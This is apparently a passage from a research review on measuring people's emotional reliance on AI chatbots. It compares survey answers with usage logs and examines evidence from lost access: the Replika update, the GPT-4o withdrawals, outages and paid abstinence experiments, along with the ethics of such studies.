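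The survey answers and usage logs broadly agree, but this doesn't show that spending more time with a chatbot causes dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to a type of topic, but participants decided how long to use the chatbot, and someone who was becoming dependent would presumably use it longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month raised dependence at all.

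The trial could also miss increases in dependence during the first week of use. Participants first answered the dependence questions at the end of that week, because the questions make little sense to someone who hasn't used the chatbot. If a woman went from 1 to 3 on the five-point scale in her first week and stayed there, the trial would record no change, and the analysis would treat her as having been dependent from the start.

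In one part of the trial, the logs and the survey answers gave opposite results. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. As expected, their conversations triggered more emotional labels than other participants' did. Yet at the end of the month they reported slightly less dependence than participants who chose their own topics and spent the same amount of time (β = −0.06). This difference faded among people who talked for longer. Among heavier users, those given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, reported more dependence than those who chose their own.

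An analyst with only the logs would have worried about the participants assigned personal topics. But their emotional conversations were part of the assignment, and people who seek out such conversations may be different. The answers and logs were more consistent on loneliness, since participants who said at the start that they were lonely later triggered more emotional labels.

### Three answers to one question about companionship

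In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured companionship in three ways among adult American users of Character.AI. They recruited people who had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. All 1,131 participants chose their main use of chatbots from a list and described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which a language model then sorted. Of these participants, 237 also donated chats for an extra $20, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

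| Evidence of companionship | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main use | 1,131 | 11.8% |
| Described the chatbot in companionship terms | 1,131 | 51.0% |
| Had at least one companionship conversation | 237 donors | 92.9% |

Of the 81 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, 39 lie between two answers that the same people gave in the same survey (11.8% and 51.0%). That part of the gap doesn't involve logs, so the full gap should not be taken as a measure of how much people hide or fail to notice what they do with chatbots.

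The first question allowed only one answer. Someone who uses Character.AI 60% for fun and 40% for company should choose entertainment, so a researcher shouldn't take that answer to mean "no companionship". The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, and its supplement includes the full questions. The wording of the options also matters. The companionship option describes chatbots as a "personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", or as a way to strengthen relations with other people, and few lonely people would describe them that way.

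The second question may have raised the share because it asked for keywords and gave four examples, "friend, system, partner, tool", two of which count as companionship. A participant in a hurry could have copied one. Also, 41.4% of participants gave a description that fitted several kinds of use.

For most people, the two answers are compatible. Of those who did not choose companionship as their main use, 46.8% still described the chatbot in companionship terms. The published percentages imply that about 83% of those who did choose it also described the chatbot this way. The difference between 11.8% and 51.0% is therefore mostly people for whom companionship was a secondary use.

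### A low threshold and a doubtful figure

The chats produced an even higher share partly because a single conversation was enough. Donors gave an average of about 20 sessions each. If one session in eight involved companionship, and these were spread at random, the share of people with at least one in 20 would be

1 − (7/8)^20 = 93%

The same 93% could come from people who spend seven eighths of their time on something else. Labelling errors would also accumulate over so many sessions.

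The classification was also broad. Zhang and colleagues found emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. One of the supplement's examples of support is a user asking a wise being for help carrying on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fictional character's problem than the user's own. The figures might have been much lower if the team had first removed purely fictional chats, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

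Zhang and colleagues report two percentages that cannot both be correct as described. They report that 92.9% of all donors had a companionship conversation, and that 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main use had one. For both to be true, about 205 of the 237 donors would have had to choose companionship as their main use, but only about 133 people in the entire sample of 1,131 did.

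People who chose companionship were not detectably more or less likely to donate, so probably around 28 of the donors had chosen it. If the 47.8% is right, the overall share would then be about 54%, not 92.9%. The published supplement describes the donors but does not resolve the conflict.

Other results suggest that the 47.8% figure is wrong. Among donors who chose entertainment as their main use, 80.13% had conversations that included emotional support and 78.85% had romantic ones. These percentages fit a group of 156 people, 125 of whom had sought support. If seeking support counts as companionship, those 125 make up 53% of all donors, so the share among donors who had not chosen companionship must be at least that high. Until the researchers correct one of the figures, it is safer to say that companionship conversations were common among donors than to quote the 92.9%.

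### Which measure predicted well-being

The three measures give very different totals, so it would help to know which best identifies people who are doing badly. Zhang and colleagues compared each with a six-item well-being score covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging.

| Measure of companionship | Difference in well-being | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main use (yes or no) | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
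| Described it that way (yes or no) | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

All three point the same way, but the sizes are not directly comparable. Choosing companionship as the main use picks out a small group with a strong interest in it, so the members should differ more from everyone else. To see how well each yes-or-no answer predicts well-being across the whole sample, one can multiply the difference by the answer's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who said yes:

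main use: 0.48 × √(0.118 × 0.882) = 0.15

description: 0.32 × √(0.510 × 0.490) = 0.16

By this standard, the two answers predict well-being equally well. The models that contain them explain the same proportion of the variation in well-being, 13.6%, although much of that comes from other facts about the person, such as being single. If the −0.27 is the effect of one standard deviation in the share of sessions, the chats predicted well-being better than either answer did. But the estimate comes from 237 volunteers, and 0.16 is well within its margin of error.

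The amount of use and its purpose gave different results. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about how intensely they used chatbots had *higher* well-being (+0.27). Two of its seven items measured daily time and the number of chatbots the person could confide in, but others measured pride in using them and regret if they disappeared, so the score mixes frequent use with enthusiasm. The positive relation may simply reflect happy people being more enthusiastic. Among the donors, when companionship was measured from their chats, the score had no clear relation to well-being (−0.08, which could easily be chance).

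Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intense users. In their model, the slope relating intensity of use to well-being is +0.30 for people who chose another main use. For those who chose companionship, it is 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero. So intense companionship users were no worse off than casual ones, but they lacked the higher well-being that accompanied intense use for other purposes.

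According to Stanford's (2026) summary, intense chatbot use among people with smaller social networks was correlated with poor well-being. But in the paper's model, intense use was associated with better well-being, more strongly for people with small networks. Participants also answered only once, so the data can't rule out that unhappiness led people to seek company from a chatbot.

### Who gives researchers their conversations

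Most people researchers could have studied never donated any data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures on this for ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific. Cheng and colleagues, whose study comes next, also lost people at several stages.

| Study | Could have donated | Donated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
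| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI chats | 1,131 | 237 | 21% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, ChatGPT histories | 2,884 | 767 | 27% |
| Cheng and colleagues, ChatGPT or Claude histories | 139 | 52 | 37% |

These low shares matter because donors in Zhang and colleagues' study differed from people who did not donate. People who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things were more likely to donate, with each additional point of self-disclosure raising the odds by about 46%. Donors were also more often single, had used the service for longer and had lower well-being. These differences would tend to make companionship look more common in the donated chats than among users in general.

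Donors could withhold chats or delete sensitive passages before uploading their logs, which would have had the opposite effect. For example, someone might share 30 fantasy adventures but leave out the one conversation about her divorce. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

It is also unclear whether heavy users were more or less likely to donate. The table in the supplement shows that more intense users were less likely to donate, but the text beside it says donors used chatbots more intensely. Both could be true if the text describes simple averages and the table compares people who are alike in other respects, but the text cites the table as its evidence.

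The team used a Heckman model in its analysis of well-being to estimate how likely each person was to donate and correct for it. The team based this correction on gender, age, relationship status and time on the service. It left out self-disclosure and intensity, two of the strongest predictors of donating, so the correction may have removed only part of the bias. The team did not apply the correction to the 92.9% figure, which is a share of donors.

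If the 92.9% is right, the share of all 1,131 participants who had a companionship conversation could range from 19%, if none of the other 894 had one, to 98%, if all of them did. Who donated their chats could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the chats and the descriptions, though an effect that large is very unlikely.

Sehgal and colleagues had a better way to check for selection. They asked the 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories to also donate records of the paid studies they had completed. The 425 who agreed and the 342 who did not had used ChatGPT almost equally often, with a median of about one conversation every four days. This suggests that the second request did little to skew the sample by frequency of use. However, more people were lost at the first request, when nearly three quarters of those eligible did not provide a history, and their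 use cannot be compared without logs.

### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of people's knowledge of their own chatbot use. They studied "oracle use", their term for asking a chatbot for a judgement or decision on a personal matter. Asking "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" counts as oracle use, but asking how different people might see the boundary does not, because the user still has to decide.

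This is reliance on a chatbot's judgement, which is different from emotional reliance. Marta might ask her chatbot which of two flats to rent without wanting any comfort, and Daniel might write to his about his mother for ten minutes without asking what to do.

The researchers described eight roles a chatbot can play, four of them oracle roles, and asked people which they had used and how often. Participants then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories to a website, where a language model labelled 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The researchers received only the labels and totals. The 52 people who finished were regular users who already consulted AI on personal matters.

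Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used most. If they had picked one of the eight roles at random, six or seven would have been right. The test is hard, because someone who used two roles almost equally can fail it by a few messages. The labels are also imperfect. The language model and a human annotator agreed only moderately well (κ = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as did two human annotators.

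The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. When an oracle role was among someone's three most frequent, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Across the group, having the chatbot make a decision ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs. Having it lay out considerations without a verdict ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs. Labelling errors would have to be heavily skewed towards oracle roles to produce this pattern.

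Afterwards, participants saw charts of their own use with examples from their messages. Thirty-five of the 52 expressed surprise, and one "kind of felt a little gross" about asking for instructions so often. Nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate. This is a weak check because people may not dispute confidently presented charts about themselves, but the examples gave them a chance to spot obvious mistakes.

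Twenty-three participants said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. Both the questionnaire and the charts were needed to show this possible sign of dependence, because participants needed the charts to see how much they used AI, and only they could say how much they wanted to use it.

### Groups that match and individuals who don't

Comparing a group's answers with the group's logs is easier than linking each person's answers to their own logs, and it protects privacy better. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, makes this group-level comparison using a short survey and anonymous ChatGPT exports. It compares how often and how long people used ChatGPT, at what times of day, how long their prompts were and what they asked for. The thesis concludes that surveys give a workable idea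 of how much people use ChatGPT, while logs also show how and for what purposes they use it. Surveys easily miss one-line exchanges and repeated small corrections.

Group averages from answers and logs can agree even when every individual's answer is wrong. Suppose Marta says that she uses her chatbot for ten minutes twice a week, and Daniel says that he sends two hundred messages a day. If their logs show the reverse, the average of their answers is still exactly right. Group figures are good enough for planning how many software licences to buy, but they can't show whether a questionnaire identifies the people who rely on a chatbot.

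*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared 766 people's answers to a depression questionnaire with their 187,093 ChatGPT conversations. Those with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about mental health, loneliness and relationships, sought support more often, and used it more late at night. But the language in the conversations predicted individual scores poorly. Given one person above the threshold for moderate symptoms and one below it, a model using this language would correctly identify the person above it 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

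The result concerns depression rather than reliance, but it shows that a log and a questionnaire can agree convincingly about groups and still disagree about many of the people in them. The results for the friend question in OpenAI's survey could hide just as much disagreement about individuals.

### Where answers and logs agree

| Subject | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | About 400 matched ChatGPT users (Phang and colleagues) | Agree on average |
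| Broad amount of use | Unlinked groups (Voncken) | Roughly agree |
| Dependence and time spent | 981 trial participants (Fang and colleagues) | Rise together |
| Dependence and emotional content | People given personal topics in the same trial | Move in opposite directions |
| Purpose | Character.AI users and donors (Zhang and colleagues) | 11.8% by main use, up to 92.9% by chats |
| Share of requests for a verdict | 52 matched donors (Cheng and colleagues) | People report too little |

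People seem to describe their general relationship with a chatbot better than the mix of things they do with it. When their answers and logs disagree, the likely reasons are that they have forgotten, that they are embarrassed, or that the answer and the log measure different things.

Forgetting should make reports less accurate for the distant past than for recent months, and it should cause both overreporting and underreporting. Reports of oracle use showed neither pattern. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at the previous six months, the period they had asked about, participants still overlooked oracle roles 49% of the time and other roles 19% of the time. Memory can be selective, but simple forgetting would not affect one kind of request so much more than others.

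People also misjudge their use of AI when they predict it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that compared predicted and actual use of AI, and actual use was higher for all four types of task. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. People may consider small requests too trivial to count, both beforehand and afterwards.

Embarrassment would explain why errors run in one direction, since Cheng and colleagues' plain-language name for oracle use, "tell me what to think or do", is unflattering. If embarrassment is the cause, people should admit more when nobody can identify their answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues tested this on a different sensitive matter, whether participants in paid online studies have used AI to help with them.

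Some of the 2,500 participants answered a direct question about AI, and 11.3% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Some lists contained three harmless statements, and others also included the sensitive statement about AI. If the average count rises from 1.20 to 1.34 when the sensitive statement is added, about 14% of people must be counting it, though nobody can tell who they are. This method gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference of about three percentage points from the direct answers could easily be due to chance.

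In the logs of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, however, 68.4% had used AI for a paid study. These were different people from those surveyed, but that explains only part of the gap. About 63% of the survey participants used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of them had used it for a study and nobody else had, that would still be 43% of the sample, three times the anonymous estimate.

Embarrassment is therefore unlikely to be the main reason here, unless participants distrusted the anonymous method too. The researchers found AI help in only 1% of submissions, and the average worker in the logs had completed more than 1,700. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a word meant might have forgotten, or might not count it as help. People may be more ashamed of needing a chatbot for company than of using one to answer a survey, and nobody has used the list method to ask about that need.

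Participants in the Character.AI study also showed little sign of embarrassment. Many who chose entertainment as their main use then called the chatbot a friend or partner. When asked whether they were proud to tell people that they used such chatbots, participants averaged 4.10 out of 7, almost exactly neutral. However, the most embarrassed users may have avoided the study.

The best explanation for that study's figures is that they come from different measures. Classifying people by their main use, a keyword or a single conversation in 20 would give different shares even if everyone remembered perfectly and felt no shame. This explanation works less well for oracle use, because the researchers described the same eight roles to the participants and the language model. Some people may have understood the descriptions differently, but self-image probably matters too. People who like to think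 for themselves may notice when they do and overlook when they ask for an answer.

None of the comparisons isolates how people would feel about losing a chatbot, the feeling that defines emotional reliance. Both the trial and the Character.AI study asked about it. The trial's questionnaire asked whether people could bear to lose access, and Character.AI users rated how sorry they would be if the chatbots were no longer available, with an average of 5.01 out of 7. But in their main analyses, both teams averaged these ratings with answers to other questions before comparing them with the logs. It is still unknown whether the people who expect to miss a chatbot most also use it differently.

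## Observing what people do when access is removed

Someone who says she would miss her chatbot is making a prediction, which researchers can test by observing what she does when she loses access to it. This happens when a service fails or a company retires a model. Researchers also run the test themselves by paying people not to use their chatbots.

### Distress, substitutes, return and recovery

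Losing access is a more direct test of emotional reliance than amount of use, because reliance depends on whether the person would feel the loss or struggle to replace the chatbot. Marta would replace hers within hours, but Daniel would have nobody to write to after his next visit to his mother.

| What to watch | Sign of emotional reliance | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Low mood or poor sleep that starts with the loss | Anger about a broken product or a missed deadline |
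| Substitution | Nothing else gives the same comfort | The person has not looked for anything else |
| Return | Coming back for comfort as soon as possible | Habit, or work that has piled up |
| Recovery | Still missing the chatbot weeks later | Something else has gone wrong in the meantime |

Breaking a promise to stay away would be a sign of dependence, provided that the person had really wanted to keep it.

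How long people lose access affects who reacts. A one-day outage has only a two-in-seven chance of falling on a day Daniel visits his mother. Short outages therefore mostly test people who use a chatbot every day.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted with users now changed the subject, and some users felt rejected.

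In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined users' reactions to the update in 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February. Before the update, the forums received about 23 negative posts and 24 positive ones a day. Afterwards, they received 141 negative and 60 positive. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the reaction.

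The share of posts mentioning mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, but this is an increase from 4 posts to 63. Replika had about 2.5 million active users at the time, and most of them presumably posted nothing, however the change affected them. The program that found these posts searched for phrases such as "I feel alone", which can appear in many contexts. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles. After the change, 321 posts mentioned a refund, so some of the anger came from customers who had lost a feature they paid for.

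In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions. This was a chance to study return and recovery, but the posts that De Freitas and colleagues analysed stop at the end of February.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, from ChatGPT in August 2025. It restored the model for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to Dataconomy.

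*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Other posts complained that the change had disrupted people's work or taken away their choice of model, so many of the protesters were not grieving. The 27% is a share of protest posts, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to write one, so the share among all GPT-4o users could be much lower. It could also be higher if the most attached users were too upset or embarrassed to post in public.

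When OpenAI announced the final removal of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people relied on it. Most users could not choose the model because they had no subscription, and someone who used it twice a week would be counted on only two days out of seven. Even 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in mid-2025 would be 700,000 people.

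Losing a model is also a different test from losing a chatbot, because people could still use ChatGPT. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people with AI companions try to preserve them through model updates, for instance by giving the new model instructions on how to behave. If someone spent a week doing this, a log would show them talking to ChatGPT as much as before, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that losing the old model hadn't mattered to them.

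De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika change with the August 2025 switch to GPT-5. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of such ChatGPT posts.

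The last figure, 15%, covers only posts that expressed such a loss, so it does not apply to ChatGPT users in general. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are a self-selecting group and that the study detected language rather than clinical illness.

### Outages and the people who post about them

An outage takes the whole chatbot away, though usually only for hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how people in a Reddit forum for Character.AI users responded when the service failed. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, and during one outage it received over 30 times as many. Many people wrote that they felt anxious, depressed or restless, or that they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

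These are the symptoms that a dependence questionnaire covers, and people reported them as they happened. But thirty times 33 posts an hour is about 1,000. Even if each post came from a different person, the posters would make up only 0.04% of the forum's roughly 2.5 million users. Some presumably only wanted to know whether the service was down, and all of them had time to post that they might otherwise have spent in the app.

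Distressed people can dominate a forum even when they are rare among users. Suppose an outage affects 100,000 users and distresses 1,000 of them. If half of the distressed users post and one in a thousand of the others do, 500 distressed people and 99 others will post. About 83% of the posters would be distressed, compared with 1% of the affected users. To estimate the true share from the posts, a researcher would need to know how likely each kind of user was to post, which the posts don't show.

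The institute also surveyed 2,028 people who resembled the British population. Of these, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures estimate the prevalence of emotional use, not of distress during an outage.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In a paid abstinence experiment, researchers find people willing to stop using a product for a certain sum, then randomly choose which of them have to stop. The others form the comparison group.

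*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) provided the model for this kind of study. The researchers asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% named less than $102, and the researchers randomly chose some of these people to stay off it. Those who did gained about an hour a day, and spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation.

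The experiment also tested whether people had known what they would be giving up. After the four weeks, those who had left Facebook asked for less money to stay away longer, though at most a little over a tenth less. They also kept using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. So people who have never been without a product may overstate what it is worth to them, even when they have to act on the price they name.

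Some studies use real offers to measure how much people would need to be paid to give up a service, but almost no one actually gives it up. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asked people how much they would accept to leave Instagram for a month, and selected only one respondent in 150 for a chance to do so. Such an offer provides almost no evidence of how people would spend the month.

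### Separating habit from self-control

Someone who refuses to give up a product may enjoy it, use it out of habit, or wish she could stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) separated habit from the wish to stop in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users.

To test whether social media use is habit-forming, researchers paid some participants to use it less for three weeks. Use fell by 39% while the payments lasted. It was still 12% lower in the three weeks after they ended and 8% lower in the three weeks after that. The lasting drop suggests that using social media today makes people want to use it more tomorrow, since without such a habit, use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

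To test for self-control problems, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave other participants a way to limit their future screen time. Participants were not paid to set limits, but their screen time fell by 16%. People who expect to use an app exactly as much as they want to have no reason to restrict themselves. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The same two tests would also work for chatbots. If Daniel had decided to call his sister instead, he might limit himself to one session a week, and a researcher could then count how often he tried to get around the limit. That count would be better evidence of dependence than his refusal of $100.

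### Products that people wish did not exist

Social pressure is another reason people may demand money to leave something that makes them unhappy. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this pressure among over 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed, using the random-draw procedure that makes honesty the best strategy. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When students imagined leaving after the other participants at their university had been paid to do so, the averages fell to $39 and $37. They then asked students about deactivating everyone's account at once, including their own. The average user would pay $24 to have this happen on TikTok and $6 on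 Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

These answers are consistent if leaving alone is unpleasant. Let u(1, X) be what someone gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what they get from staying off it. A world without the product counts as zero. Then

price to leave alone = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

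value of the product's existence = u(1, X)

On average, TikTok users would need to be paid $55 to leave while others stay, and they value the platform's existence at −$24. The average user is therefore $24 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist, but would be $79 worse off if they left while others stayed (u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79). Paying to keep the account is sensible, even though the user would be better off if nobody had one.

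The students thought there was about a 45% chance that the researchers would really carry out the mass deactivation, so these prices are less reliable than those for leaving alone. But the same questions about map apps gave a clearly positive value, which suggests that the method doesn't produce a negative value for every product.

People can be in this kind of trap only if they fear being left behind by other users. Marta might be, if her clients now expect translations at a speed that only AI makes possible. Daniel isn't, since nobody would notice if he stopped writing to his chatbot. When someone uses AI privately for emotional reasons, a misleading refusal is more likely to come from habit or lack of self-control.

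### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Researchers extended paid-abstinence experiments to chatbots in the summer of 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group served as a comparison because its members had also agreed to stop and been paid to do so.

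A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, which would also reveal use on a phone. People in the two-week group earned $80 if they complied. Of the 263 who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect (p = 0.028). The people who went without AI for longer also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

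Most of these people (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. If most had relied on it for comfort, the two-week group should have felt worse, at least for a while. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary users cope with two weeks without AI. The age of people's ChatGPT accounts predicted how much their loneliness fell, but the daily time they reported spending on it did not.

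The loneliness result warrants some caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), although adjusting for this gave similar results.

Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group and reported spending much less time on AI. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The records covered only ChatGPT and the estimates were imprecise, so a real difference could have been missed. The two-week group may also have underreported their use because they thought they ought to show restraint after two weeks of practice. It is unclear from this evidence whether a break from ChatGPT weakens the habit as a break from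 Facebook does.

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study in which participants use AI normally, then have a block they can bypass, then a full block, and then normal access again. The first block is useful because it shows who gives in when they could hold out, which a full block can't show because it leaves participants no choice. Daily questions could help to show why they give in.

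### Liking a chatbot and wanting it back

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel a strong urge to play a machine he no longer enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split among chatbot users.

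Researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the language model's internal calculations to produce five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to acting very keen on a relationship. They assigned people at random to a version, and also to either emotional topics or British politics.

After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. On a scale of 0 to 100, the warm versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This sadness grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

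At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% still chose to do it. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left at once, so the feelings people reported about the separation were consistent with their choices.

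Some of the people who said goodbye may only have been polite or curious. To check this, Kirk and colleagues offered the same choice to a separate group after a single session, and the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. Courtesy alone would not explain that difference, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random. The warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but also high for the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. A goodbye is therefore an ambiguous sign of attachment, since it may sometimes be a last attempt to get a kind word.

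The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% figure alone is too weak to support their description of this group as showing signals of dependency formation. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, 28% would have shown both by chance. Fewer did, because liking and wanting tended to move together. The sorting also ignored the size of the changes, so a tiny rise in sadness counted as much as a large one.

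The differences between randomly assigned groups are more convincing. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, and about 9 points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. A chatbot's design can apparently make people want it more while they enjoy it less. The trial ended when participants lost access, so we don't know whether they would have suffered without the chatbot. Asking them a week later what they now did with those ten minutes would have tested reliance.

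### Who is missing, and where they go instead

People who rely on a chatbot are the least likely to sell their access to it. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would stop for $40 a week. The usage requirement excludes Daniel, and Marta would have refused the payment because she would lose far more than that in fees. The team screened 7,900 people and reports that 2,895 would accept the payment.

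Even a modest difference in willingness to take part can leave a study with very few emotionally reliant people. Suppose 5% of users rely on ChatGPT emotionally, and 10% of them would accept the offer, compared with 40% of everyone else. Reliant people would then make up 0.5 out of every 38.5 volunteers, or 1.3%, which is about four of the 306 people in the two-week group. If all four got worse by two standard deviations, the group's average would move by less than 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment of this size could not detect such a small change in the average, so researchers should also report how many individuals got much worse.

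Raising the payment would bring in more reliant people, but it would also give them more reason to cheat. The browser extension could not detect someone talking to Replika on a phone, and that person would lose $80 by admitting it. If participants secretly switch to another chatbot, the researchers will record two calm weeks and wrongly conclude that these people didn't need any chatbot, rather than just the one they gave up.

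Switching to another chatbot can be useful evidence rather than a flaw in the data. If a user lost one chatbot and was just as comfortable with another by the next evening, they would rely on having some chatbot to write to, but not on a particular one. Someone who tried six others and wept because none of them sounded right would be attached to one companion. Blocking a single product tests for attachment to that product, while blocking all of them tests for reliance on chatbots in general. Researchers can distinguish the two only if they know what people used instead.

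### Taking support away from people in distress

An experiment that removes access could do the most harm to the people from whom researchers could learn the most about reliance. After the Replika change, the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Wanting to measure such a loss would not be a good enough reason for a researcher to cause one deliberately.

Studies usually protect people at high risk by excluding them. For a chatbot study, that would at least mean anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, anyone in an acute crisis and anyone who has no other source of support. The entry criteria that Zhao and colleagues list cover use, browser and price, but not mental health. That may be defensible in a study of people who mostly want help with work, but not in a study of companion users. However, the payment already puts off many of the most reliant people,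 and exclusion removes more of them from the sample. Researchers should therefore publish how many people they excluded and why, so that nobody reads a mild average reaction as applying to everyone.

Kirk and colleagues faced an easier problem, because they had supplied the chatbot and removing it left people roughly where they had started. They still gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the team, weekly educational material, and, at the end of the study, information about relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical problems. An experiment that removes an AI companion someone has had for two years would need more safeguards, including a person to call and a way to restore access within minutes.

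A bonus that depends on lasting the full two weeks puts pressure on a participant to continue when she should stop, especially if she needs the money. Researchers would reduce that pressure by paying for each day completed and paying in full anyone who leaves because of distress. They could then count a request to have the chatbot back early as a result rather than a breach of the rules.

Researchers could also withdraw access gradually. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. In an experiment, reducing access in steps would let researchers stop at the first sign of harm, but it would also change what they measure. Someone who has had a month to rebuild a friendship may hardly react when she finally loses access to the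 chatbot, even if losing it suddenly would have been terrible for her.

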